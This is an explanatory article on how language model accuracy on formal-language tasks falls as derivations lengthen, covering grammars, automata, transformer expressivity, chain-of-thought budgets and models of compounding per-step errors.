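# How language model accuracy on formal reasoning tasks falls as derivations get longer

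## Formal languages, derivations and how computational steps are counted

Large language models are programs that continue a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. They can be given tasks with exact rules, such as running an abstract machine on an input, deciding whether a string obeys a grammar, or writing a string that does. These tasks are well suited to studying how much a model's accuracy falls as a task requires more computational steps, and why, because an ordinary program can check every answer and researchers can make the tasks longer without changing the rules.

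Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, cite an early finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 reasoned worse as the computation behind a problem grew deeper. This decline is hard to measure because a single task has several step counts, which can differ by a factor of more than two thousand for a string of only fifty symbols. It is even harder to explain, because whatever adds steps to a task tends to add something else as well, such as a longer prompt or a longer answer. Any such confound could itself explain the fall in accuracy.

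### One language, one grammar, one machine

A formal language is a set of strings with exact rules for membership. One example is a^n b^n, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains ab, aabb and aaabbb, but not aab or abab. Because the set is infinite, defining it requires a finite description rather than a complete list.

A grammar is such a description: a finite list of rewriting rules that generates the strings of the language. It uses placeholders, or nonterminals, which by custom are capital letters, and terminals, which are the symbols of the finished string. For a^n b^n two rules are enough. The rule S → aSb puts one more a and one more b around the placeholder, and the rule S → ab ends the process. Starting from S, a derivation of aaabbb runs

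S ⇒ aSb ⇒ aaSbb ⇒ aaabbb

with the wrapping rule twice and the ending rule once. That is three rule applications, so the derivation length is 3, and for a^n b^n in general it is n. This grammar is context-free. In the definition that Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) give in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, every rule of a context-free grammar replaces a single nonterminal, whatever stands to its left or right, and a string belongs to the language if some derivation from the start symbol S ends in it.

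One can also draw a derivation as a tree, with S at the root and the symbols that replaced each nonterminal directly below it. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures the depth of such a parse tree as the number of edges between the root and a leaf. The tree for aaabbb has depth 3, because each new S is a child of the previous one.

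An automaton describes the language from the other side. It is an abstract machine that reads symbols and changes state by fixed rules, and at the end it accepts the string or rejects it. States alone will not do for a^n b^n: the machine would have to remember how many a's it has read, and a fixed number of states cannot hold an unlimited count. A stack solves the problem. For each a, the machine puts a marker on the stack. At the first b it takes a marker off and moves to a second state, where it tolerates only b's and takes off one marker for each. It accepts if the stack is empty when the input ends. On aaabbb it goes through these transitions:

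| Transition | Symbol | Action | Markers on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | add a marker | 1 |
| 2 | a | add a marker | 2 |
| 3 | a | add a marker | 3 |
| 4 | b | remove a marker, change state | 2 |
| 5 | b | remove a marker | 1 |
| 6 | b | remove a marker | 0 |
| 7 | end of input | stack empty, accept | 0 |

The input aab ends with a marker left on the stack, and on abab the machine reaches an a in its second state, where it has no move. The stack machine needs seven transitions for a string that the grammar produces in three rule applications.

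### The Chomsky hierarchy and the two kinds of task

The linguist Noam Chomsky ordered formal languages by the kind of grammar needed to generate them, and each level corresponds to a kind of machine that can recognize its languages.

| Level | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (Type 3) | Finite automaton | A fixed number of states | Strings with an even number of a's |
| Context-free (Type 2) | Pushdown automaton | States and a stack | a^n b^n |
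| Context-sensitive (Type 1) | Linear-bounded automaton | A tape no longer than the input | a^n b^n c^n |
| Recursively enumerable (Type 0) | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Computer programs that eventually halt |

Each level includes the ones above it in the table. A machine with one stack can recognize a^n b^n but not a^n b^n c^n, because matching the b's to the a's uses up the markers and leaves none to compare with the c's.

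In a recognition task, the model decides whether a given string belongs to a language, and in a generation task it produces a string that satisfies the language's rules. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChomskyBench, a benchmark with both kinds of task at all four levels of the hierarchy. The paper illustrates both with the language a^n b^n. The recognition example is to decide whether aaabbb belongs to the language, and the generation example is to produce a valid string with n = 5.

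Generation and recognition can take very different amounts of computation. In *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, Peyrichou (2026) points out that free generation, where any valid string will do, takes time proportional to the derivation length at every level below Type 0. Recognition gets harder at each higher level, from linear time for regular languages to undecidable at Type 0, where no program can answer every case. The recogniser must find a derivation for the string it is given, while the generator can choose any derivation as it goes. Peyrichou also warns that generating a string that must meet further conditions can be as hard as parsing or harder.

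A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy does not determine how many steps it takes. A finite automaton that reads a thousand symbols makes a thousand transitions, while a Turing machine on a short input may halt after five. A benchmark cannot pose undecidable questions and still check the answers, so the Type 0 tasks in ChomskyBench ask the model to trace particular runs of a machine. When accuracy drops from one level to the next, the kind of memory required and the length of the run may both have changed.

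### Measures that disagree

There are at least five measures of how much computation a task requires. String length is the easiest to measure. Derivation length counts rule applications or machine transitions by a stated method. These two counts are best kept separate because a grammar and a machine for the same language can give different totals. Parse depth measures nesting. Asymptotic complexity describes how the work of an algorithm grows with the input, ignoring constant factors and slower-growing terms. Running time is how long a real program takes to complete the task.

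Two more methods for recognizing a^n b^n show how much these can differ. A single-tape Turing machine can cross off the leftmost a, walk right to the first remaining b, cross that off, then walk back and repeat, with a last sweep to check that no b is left. The second method is a general parser, which works for any context-free grammar. The textbook choice is CYK, named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami. It requires rules in Chomsky normal form, where each rule produces either two nonterminals or one terminal. In this form, a^n b^n takes five rules: S → AT, S → AB, T → SB, A → a and B → b. CYK fills in a table that records which nonterminals can produce each stretch of the string. For stretches of two or more symbols, it tries every way to split the stretch in two and every rule that might join the parts.

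| Measure | aaabbb | 25 a's, 25 b's | General n |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length | 6 | 50 | 2n |
| Derivation length, two-rule grammar | 3 | 25 | n |
| Derivation length, five-rule grammar | 11 | 99 | 4n − 1 |
| Parse depth, two-rule grammar | 3 | 25 | n |
| Parse depth, five-rule grammar | 6 | 50 | 2n |
| Transitions, stack machine | 7 | 51 | 2n + 1 |
| Transitions, Turing machine | 25 | 1,301 | 2n^2 + 2n + 1 |
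| Rule checks, CYK table | 117 | 62,575 | 4n^3 + 3n |

Every row uses the same language, and every entry in a column uses the same string. If n doubles, the derivation doubles in length, the Turing machine's run grows about fourfold and the CYK table needs about eight times the work. A plot of a model's accuracy against "steps" would therefore look different depending on which row was used for the horizontal axis. The five-rule grammar is in Chomsky normal form, where every derivation of a string of length l has exactly 2l − 1 rule applications, whatever the grammar. CYK takes cubic time to find that derivation, so derivation length can badly understate the work of a recogniser that does not yet have the derivation.

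A string with shallower nesting can need a longer computation. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained very small models, of about a million parameters, on strings of correctly nested brackets. One task was to output the brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. The worked solution removes one bracket pair at a time until only that path is left. It removes 16 pairs from a string of 32 pairs nested 16 deep, but 28 if the 32 pairs are nested only 4 deep.

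The same experiment shows that length and depth can be separate difficulties for a trained network, which is a reason to measure them separately when testing models. After training without worked solutions on strings of 32 pairs at depth 16, the models got 99.8% of new strings of that kind right. Validity fell to 34.9% when only the number of pairs changed, and to 0.0% when only the depth changed. These were tiny networks trained on a narrow set of data, so the percentages should not be applied to commercial models.

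Running time is an imperfect measure of computational steps because it also depends on the programming language, the hardware and the programmer's skill. *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* (2026) reduces some of this variation by implementing six parsing algorithms, including CYK, in a single Rust framework before timing them. Dong and colleagues use a program's running time as a proxy for the number of steps in a task.

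### A step count belongs to a method

One can check aaabbb by counting the a's and the b's, comparing the two numbers, and confirming that no a follows a b, without simulating a stack. A person who does this one symbol at a time takes about as many steps as the stack machine, while a person who recognizes groups of symbols at a glance takes fewer. A Python program can do the counting with two calls to a built-in function. If a model answers by counting, the number of stack machine transitions, let alone the Turing machine's 1,301 moves, does not measure the work it did.

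For this reason, derivation length is meaningful only for a given method. Some tasks specify the method. One ChomskyBench task lists the transitions of a linear-bounded automaton that recognises even-length palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The model has to run the automaton on abba and report the number of steps, the final state and two counts of marks on the tape. Recognising that abba is a palindrome would give it only the final state, not the step count or the tape counts.

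However, the printed rules do not always determine the next move. For two pairs of state and symbol, they include two conflicting moves: continue to the right, or mark the symbol and turn back. The checking program selects one using the head's position and past directions, which the printed rules do not use. The expected step count therefore depends on that program, and a model could follow the printed rules faithfully and still arrive at a different number.

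### Why a transformer needs to write things down

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions of the text in parallel, using a mechanism called attention that lets each position draw on the others. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that can run in sequence, each depending on the previous result, has a limit that does not rise with input length.

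Some problems fit within this limit easily. Jerad and colleagues note that their idealised transformer can count how often a symbol occurs and check two positions for equality, provided that its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to recognise a^n b^n at any length, in one pass and with no intermediate text. Problems where step k needs the result of step k − 1 do not fit as easily. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the proven results on such problems in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With the same logarithmic precision, a transformer that answers without intermediate text recognises only languages in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates.

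Running an arbitrary finite automaton probably lies outside TC0. The problem is complete for NC1, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If fixed-depth transformers could run every automaton, TC0 and NC1 would be equal, and most complexity theorists expect they are not. One hard case is an automaton that tracks the order of five objects through a long series of swaps. This task is at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, below a^n b^n, which a transformer can handle by counting. Benchmark tasks higher in the hierarchy may therefore not be harder for a transformer. For this reason, Kolaitis and Sengupta prefer to assess transformers using circuit complexity rather than the Chomsky hierarchy.

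A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The model makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones because the tokens already written are part of its input. A chain of thought for the stack machine's run on aaabbb could be as short as "1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, accept".

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that t tokens of this kind suffice to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. The tokens record the machine's state, what it writes and where its head moves. Because the transformer has no tape, it has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up all earlier head movements to get the current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol from that step. They also proved an upper bound on the transformer's power. If a transformer can solve a problem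 with t tokens on inputs of length n, a Turing machine can solve it in time of roughly t^2 + n^2, up to logarithmic factors.

With the survey's later refinements, this gives a scale of budgets for an input of length n:

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only languages in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages; nothing that needs more than about n^2 time |
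| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Whatever a Turing machine can recognise |

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, and some of them assume a simplified form of attention. They don't establish whether training ever finds such weights, which Kolaitis and Sengupta call a central challenge for the field. Valle and Reid's small models offer a little evidence that the written steps must carry content. In one test, the models solved the bracket-path task at a range of intermediate depths left out of their training. They got 80.5% right when trained on bare answers and 98.0% when trained with worked solutions. When dots replaced the content of the worked solutions, validity fell to 4.3%. The extra tokens alone therefore did not help, which fits the idea that a chain of thought works as a memory for intermediate results.

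### How long the chain must be for context-free recognition

Suppose that the prompt contains a context-free grammar of G rules and a string of length l, and the model must decide whether the grammar generates the string. The CYK table covers about l^2/2 substrings, each with up to l places to split, and the algorithm checks up to G rules at each split. Standard parsing time therefore grows as G·l^3. This formula omits constant factors, so it shows how the number of steps grows but estimates the total poorly. For aaabbb and its five rules, it gives 1,080, while the actual count was 117.

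In *RELIC*, a benchmark that poses this kind of question, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) use parsing time to predict that the number of chain-of-thought steps a language model needs must grow at least as fast as G·l^1.7 and need not grow faster than G·l^6, where G is the size of the grammar and l is the length of the string. With 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, the lower formula gives about 390,000 and the upper one about 7.8 trillion. Dong and colleagues list an output limit of 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's o3 model. The comparison is loose because the formulas leave out constants, but it shows why one would expect a model to reach its output limit at some combination of grammar size and string length.

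Petty and colleagues state the two exponents without deriving them and refer to Merrill and Sabharwal for the translation. The upper exponent is easy to reconstruct, because the theorem about t tokens concerns Turing machines without random access to memory, and running an algorithm such as CYK on one can square its running time, from l^3 to l^6.

The lower exponent is more doubtful. Since t tokens correspond to at most about t^2 units of Turing machine time, proving by this route that l^1.7 tokens are necessary would require recognition to take at least l^3.4 time, and CYK is already faster than that. If recognition did require cubic time, the argument would give a lower bound of about l^1.5 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal claim only that a chain proportional in length to the string cannot handle all context-free languages unless those languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time. The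 chain probably has to grow faster than the string, but this is unproved because the best proven lower bounds on parsing time are below quadratic.

In 1975 Leslie Valiant showed how to recognise a context-free language by multiplying matrices, in time l^ω, where ω is the exponent of the fastest possible matrix multiplication. For decades the best known upper bound on ω was about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the proof from the complex numbers to every field. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit construction that multiplies integer matrices in about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. This improvement also applies to parsing, because Valiant's method needs only matrices of zeros and ones, which can be treated as integers.

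*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a further OpenAI result, a preprint of 24 November that gives the exponent as exactly 9/4. A computer has checked part of the proof. If the whole proof is correct, the old conjecture that the exponent is 2 is false, and matrix multiplication cannot bring parsing time below l^2.25. A parser that used some other method could still be faster.

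For a fixed grammar, both exponents in the RELIC prediction therefore look too high. Squaring l^2.25 gives an upper bound of about l^4.5 instead of l^6, and this bound is lower still if Valiant's method runs on a Turing machine without the squaring. The lower bound from Merrill and Sabharwal's limit is now at most about l^1.125.

In practice, much less has changed. A language model is unlikely to write out a fast matrix multiplication in prose, and the parser comparison in Rust implemented Valiant's algorithm with an older table-lookup technique. For strings of a few dozen symbols, and for a model that writes out its attempts at a parse, G·l^3 is still the sensible measure of parsing work.

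These figures are for the worst grammars, and particular grammars can take far less time to parse. A grammar is unambiguous if no string has more than one parse tree. *Average-Case Parsing of Unambiguous Context-Free Grammars* (Inaba, 2026) gives a parser for every such grammar that takes at most about l^2 time, and about l^1.5 on average over random strings. Languages like a^n b^n take linear time, and Inaba knows of no specific unambiguous grammar without a linear-time parsing method.

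Jerad and colleagues find a similar gradient for transformers that repeat some of their layers and have blank padding symbols as scratch space. Their construction for arbitrary context-free languages uses about l^6 padding symbols. It needs l^3 if the grammar is unambiguous, and l^2 if each rule also has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side, as in the two-rule grammar for a^n b^n. (The exponent 6 here refers to blank padding and is unrelated to the 6 in RELIC, which refers to written steps.) In the general case and the l^2 case, the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of l, even when the parse tree is as deep as the string is long, because the method cuts the tree near its middle and works on the parts at the same time. A test set with both ambiguous and unambiguous grammars therefore mixes problems that require very different amounts of work at the same G and l.

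### Scores and correlation

Many formal tasks ask for an answer in several parts, like the four numbers and labels in the palindrome task. Exact accuracy is the share of tasks on which every part is correct. Pass ratio is the average share of an answer's parts that are correct. For t tasks, where task i has p_i parts,

exact accuracy = (number of tasks with all parts correct) / t

pass ratio = (1/t) · Σ (correct parts of task i) / p_i

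A model that gets three of the four parts of the palindrome task right scores 0 for exact accuracy and 0.75 for pass ratio. Pass ratio is never lower than exact accuracy, and the gap widens with the number of parts. If each part had an independent 80% chance of being right, four-part answers would have a pass ratio of 0.80 and an exact accuracy of 0.41.

The Pearson correlation says how closely two quantities, x and y, follow a straight line. With x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

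r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)^2 · Σ(y − ȳ)^2 )

and it runs from −1, where all points lie on a falling line, to 1, where they lie on a rising one. A value near 0 means that no straight line fits, which is weaker than saying that the two quantities are unrelated. Take a success rate that halves with every additional step, and measure it at one step, two steps and so on up to ten. The number of steps determines the success rate completely, yet the correlation comes out at −0.80, because the curve bends.

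## How errors at single steps accumulate over a long execution

The stack machine makes seven transitions on aaabbb, and the Turing machine makes 1,301 on 25 a's followed by 25 b's. If a language model writes out these runs and each transition has a small chance of going wrong, the longer run is more likely to contain an error. The simplest account of this assumes that every step is right with the same probability p, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never repairs an error. A run of n steps then succeeds only if all n steps are right, which has probability

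p · p · … · p = p^n

| p | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 |

A model completes a run of n steps half the time when p^n = 1/2, which gives n = ln(1/2) / ln p, or about 0.69/(1 − p) when p is close to 1. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases this run length from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

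### Guessing hides the decline

Recognition tasks need a correction, because a yes/no answer can be right by luck. Suppose that a model that gets all n steps right also gives the right verdict, and that a model that slips anywhere gives a verdict that is right half the time. Then

accuracy = p^n + (1 − p^n) · 1/2 = 1/2 + (1/2) p^n

With p = 0.99, accuracy on a task that asks for the machine's whole final tape would fall from 90% at 10 steps to 37% at 100 and almost zero at 1,000. Accuracy on the yes/no version would fall from 95% to 68% to 50% at the same lengths. Computing 2 × accuracy − 1 recovers p^n but doubles the sampling error. On 200 strings, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the estimate of p^n has a margin of about 14 points, which is too wide to distinguish 10% from zero.

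The formula also holds for a model that answers "no" whenever it loses track, as long as half the strings belong to the language. Its accuracy is p^n on members and 100% on non-members. Reporting the two scores separately would show the decline on members, which is harder to see in the average.

The estimate also assumes that runs with errors give the right verdict half the time, which does not always hold. In the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of a's, each error flips the state, so the verdict is right exactly when the number of errors is even. The probability of this is 1/2 + (1/2)(2p − 1)^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 100 steps, this is 57%, compared with 68% under the assumption.

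### Per-step accuracy and survival rate

The survival rate S(k) is the share of runs with no error up to step k. Per-step accuracy q_k is the chance that step k is right, given that all earlier steps were. Each follows from the other:

S(k) = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_k and q_k = S(k) / S(k − 1)

Suppose that 180 of 200 runs are free of errors after step 10 and 171 after step 11. Survival at step 11 is 171/200, or 85.5%. Per-step accuracy at step 11 is 171/180, or 95%, because it counts only the runs that were still correct after step 10. Survival after n steps is the product of the per-step accuracies q_1 through q_n, which equals p^n when every q_k equals p. Turing machines and tag systems, which rewrite a string by deleting symbols at the front and adding others at the end, are convenient for measuring survival and per-step accuracy because a program can check each transition that a model writes.

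Many papers define "step accuracy" differently. Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if the model correctly updates its own previous state, even if that state was already wrong. A 100-step run whose only error is at step 3 scores 99% on their measure, but it counts as surviving only through step 2.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to know the values beforehand or plan which ones to add, because it is given both the dictionary and the words. The length of the task is the number of turns times the number of words per turn.

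In the main experiment, each turn had one word and the models had to answer without a chain of thought. The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% survival within 15 turns. A constant per-turn accuracy p would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that, so accuracy on the first turn was a poor predictor of accuracy on later turns. Larger models lasted longer, and changing the sampling temperature made little difference.

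Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the step separately to find out which was hard. Over long conversations, the model was nearly perfect at looking up a value without keeping a total, and at adding two given numbers. When it received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, its accuracy declined slowly but stayed well above its accuracy on the full task. The difficulty therefore seems to be looking up values while also maintaining a state, which running an automaton from a printed transition table also requires.

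Accuracy depended on how the steps were divided into turns, whereas p^n predicts the same accuracy for 100 steps in 100 short turns or 10 long ones. With the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with a few long ones. Gemma 3 12B did best at either extreme and failed badly in between. Without a chain of thought, none of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models could sustain even two words per turn.

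Sinha and colleagues found the largest number of words that each model could sum correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could each sum at most six words. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, could sum many more. The last column below gives the constant error rate that would produce each result under p^n.

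| Model (2025) | Words summed in one turn | Implied errors per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These are effective rates, since a model may add numbers in groups or check its work. A transformer could also in principle do addition in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of two-by-two matrix multiplications, which probably need sequential work. Models without a chain of thought could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again extended the range considerably.

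### Errors that breed errors

In the running-sum task, the accuracy of single turns fell as the conversation went on. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-prone record with more errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as errors in the history became more common.

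Self-conditioning cannot explain why survival falls. A run survives only until its first error, and before that point its history contains no errors to copy. Survival therefore depends on accuracy after an error-free history. The three largest models kept this accuracy nearly constant for 100 turns, so p^n is a reasonable approximation for them over that range. Self-conditioning does lower the pass ratio, because parts of the answer that come after the first mistake are more likely to be wrong. It also makes recovery less likely in tasks where recovery is possible.

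*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, p^n would give a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, on tasks about four times as long, but the measured rate was 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in their errors. But persistence cannot make a first error more likely, and if errors cluster in some runs while the average error rate stays the same, more runs have no errors. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, which is better evidence of a changing error rate.

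Other evidence suggests that a model's own errors do more harm than extra text does. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small code models lost 6.1 points when their own failed attempt was in the prompt, while a similar amount of correct code for other problems did not lower their scores.

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma 3 models with an ordinary chain of thought were still affected. Wrong attempts at the same problem can still lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two incorrect solutions in the prompts of 11 reasoning models and told the models to check them first. On ten difficult competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52%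 to 18% with one wrong solution. GPT-5's fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not change.

All of these experiments place the errors in the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) argues that studies of self-conditioning with artificial histories cannot separate the record of an error from its consequences, because they have no outside environment. This objection matters less when a model simulates an automaton in text, because the written record is the only state.

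### What repair does to the curve

If a model can notice and correct its errors, accuracy stops falling towards zero. Let a correct run go wrong with probability e at each step, and let a run that has gone wrong return to the correct state with probability r. After n steps, the share of runs in the correct state is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)^n

If a correct run goes wrong with probability e = 0.01 at each step and a wrong run is repaired with probability r = 0.09, the share of correct runs levels off at 90%. Without repair, only 37% of runs would be correct after 100 steps. The survival rate, which is the share of runs that have never had an error, is p^n after n steps with or without repair, where p = 1 − e.

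In some automata, a model's errors correct themselves. For example, the state of a machine that accepts strings ending in b depends only on the latest symbol, so an error disappears at the next step and the verdict is right with probability p at any length. In a machine that checks for an even number of a's, later symbols never correct an error. Both machines have two states and make n transitions on n symbols, so we cannot predict how accuracy will fall from derivation length alone.

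There is little sign that models often repair errors. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to Kimi K2.5, arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Counting a model as correct if any of its answers was right, not just its first, raised average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For seven models, 12–20% of examples had a right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. Some of those may be repairs, but a wrong value also doesn't affect the answer if no later step uses it.

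Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample contains only failures, so it would miss any run that recovered fully.

Asking models to correct their own errors can also cause problems. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total before each update. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but ran out of context sooner because the checks took up space. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and some of their rechecks contained new arithmetic errors.

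### Voting over single steps

Voting raises p itself. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sampled answers to a single step until one answer led every other by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 and a lead of k = 3, the error rate per step drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to 99.9%. The lead k only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of steps.

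Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs that takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each move was a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. With k = 3, the system completed every move without an error. Single-step error rates had stayed stable as the number of disks grew, as the constant-p assumption requires. However, errors were not fully independent. More steps than expected began with two wrong votes, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced these correlated errors.

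Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, which can happen whenever p is below 1/2. That may be why voting helped so little in the running-sum task, where Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over Gemma 3 12B's answers at each turn. With two words per turn and no chain of thought, the model seldom found the right total. The votes also shared the same conversation history, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a short, fresh prompt.

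### Steps of unequal difficulty

If some steps are harder than others, the survival rate is the product of the individual success probabilities q_k. For a run of fixed length, p can stand for their geometric mean. The shape of the curve changes only if the mix of easy and hard steps changes with length.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk and that their number k grows more slowly than the length n:

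P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key and other tokens. The Turing machine for a^n b^n shows how this could happen. On 25 pairs it makes 1,301 transitions, but it turns around only about 50 times, and the rest of the run is mostly walking past symbols. If errors occurred only at the turns, doubling n would double the number of risky steps while the run grew about fourfold. Accuracy would then fall much more slowly than p^n predicts from the total number of transitions. Tasks in which the numbers grow at each step can have the opposite problem, with later steps harder than earlier ones.

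Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that errors were concentrated at particular steps when gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a standard hash function, through 196 dependent tool calls. The most common new error was in rotating the four stored values at the end of each round, and several runs skipped from round 39 to round 48. Of the 34 completed runs on one provider's servers, 21 were correct, which under p^n implies a per-step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20% and the implied per-step accuracy to about 99.2%.

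### Curve shapes that count against independent errors

If the success rate over n steps is p^n, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four kinds of synthetic task. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the other eight looked more like sudden drops. On a task of following a hidden chain with tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps. Squaring that rate gives 75% at 16 steps, but the measured rate was 13%. All the rates are multiples of 1/15, which suggests only 15 runs per combination of conditions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

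Mittal also reports that mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last, and interprets this as a rising error rate. But if few steps count as correct after a first error, the mean would fall even if p were constant. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring accuracy at each step only in runs with no earlier errors.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fitted their data poorly. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing lists. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention add up over the length c of the task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can occur. With q = 2 it simplifies to

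accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c^2))

This curve stays near 100%, then drops and ends in a long tail. The formula fitted many of the tasks well but failed completely on one. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about equally well, so the good fit doesn't establish how errors accumulate.

The curve departs in the opposite way, falling early and then flattening, when a test pools tasks or models with different error rates. Those with high error rates fail early, so the ones that remain increasingly have low error rates. The table compares three curves that all pass through 50% at 100 steps. The middle row assumes that each task has a constant error rate and that these rates are exponentially distributed across tasks with a mean of 1%.

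| Curve | 50 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | 71% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Mixed error rates | 67% | 33% | 20% | 9% | 25 |
| Threshold (q = 2) | 94% | 16% | 4% | 0.7% | 66 |

In Panda and colleagues' results, average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Extrapolating the 5-step figure with p^n would give about 0.015% at 95 steps. The gap shows the effect of pooling, because the average covers 15 models of very different ability and problems of different difficulty. Accuracy was 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

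The written steps come much closer to a constant error rate. In the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 88.8% to 28.4%. A constant per-step accuracy of about 96% would give the first figure and 25% for the second, so a fixed error rate can explain most of the fall without steps becoming harder.

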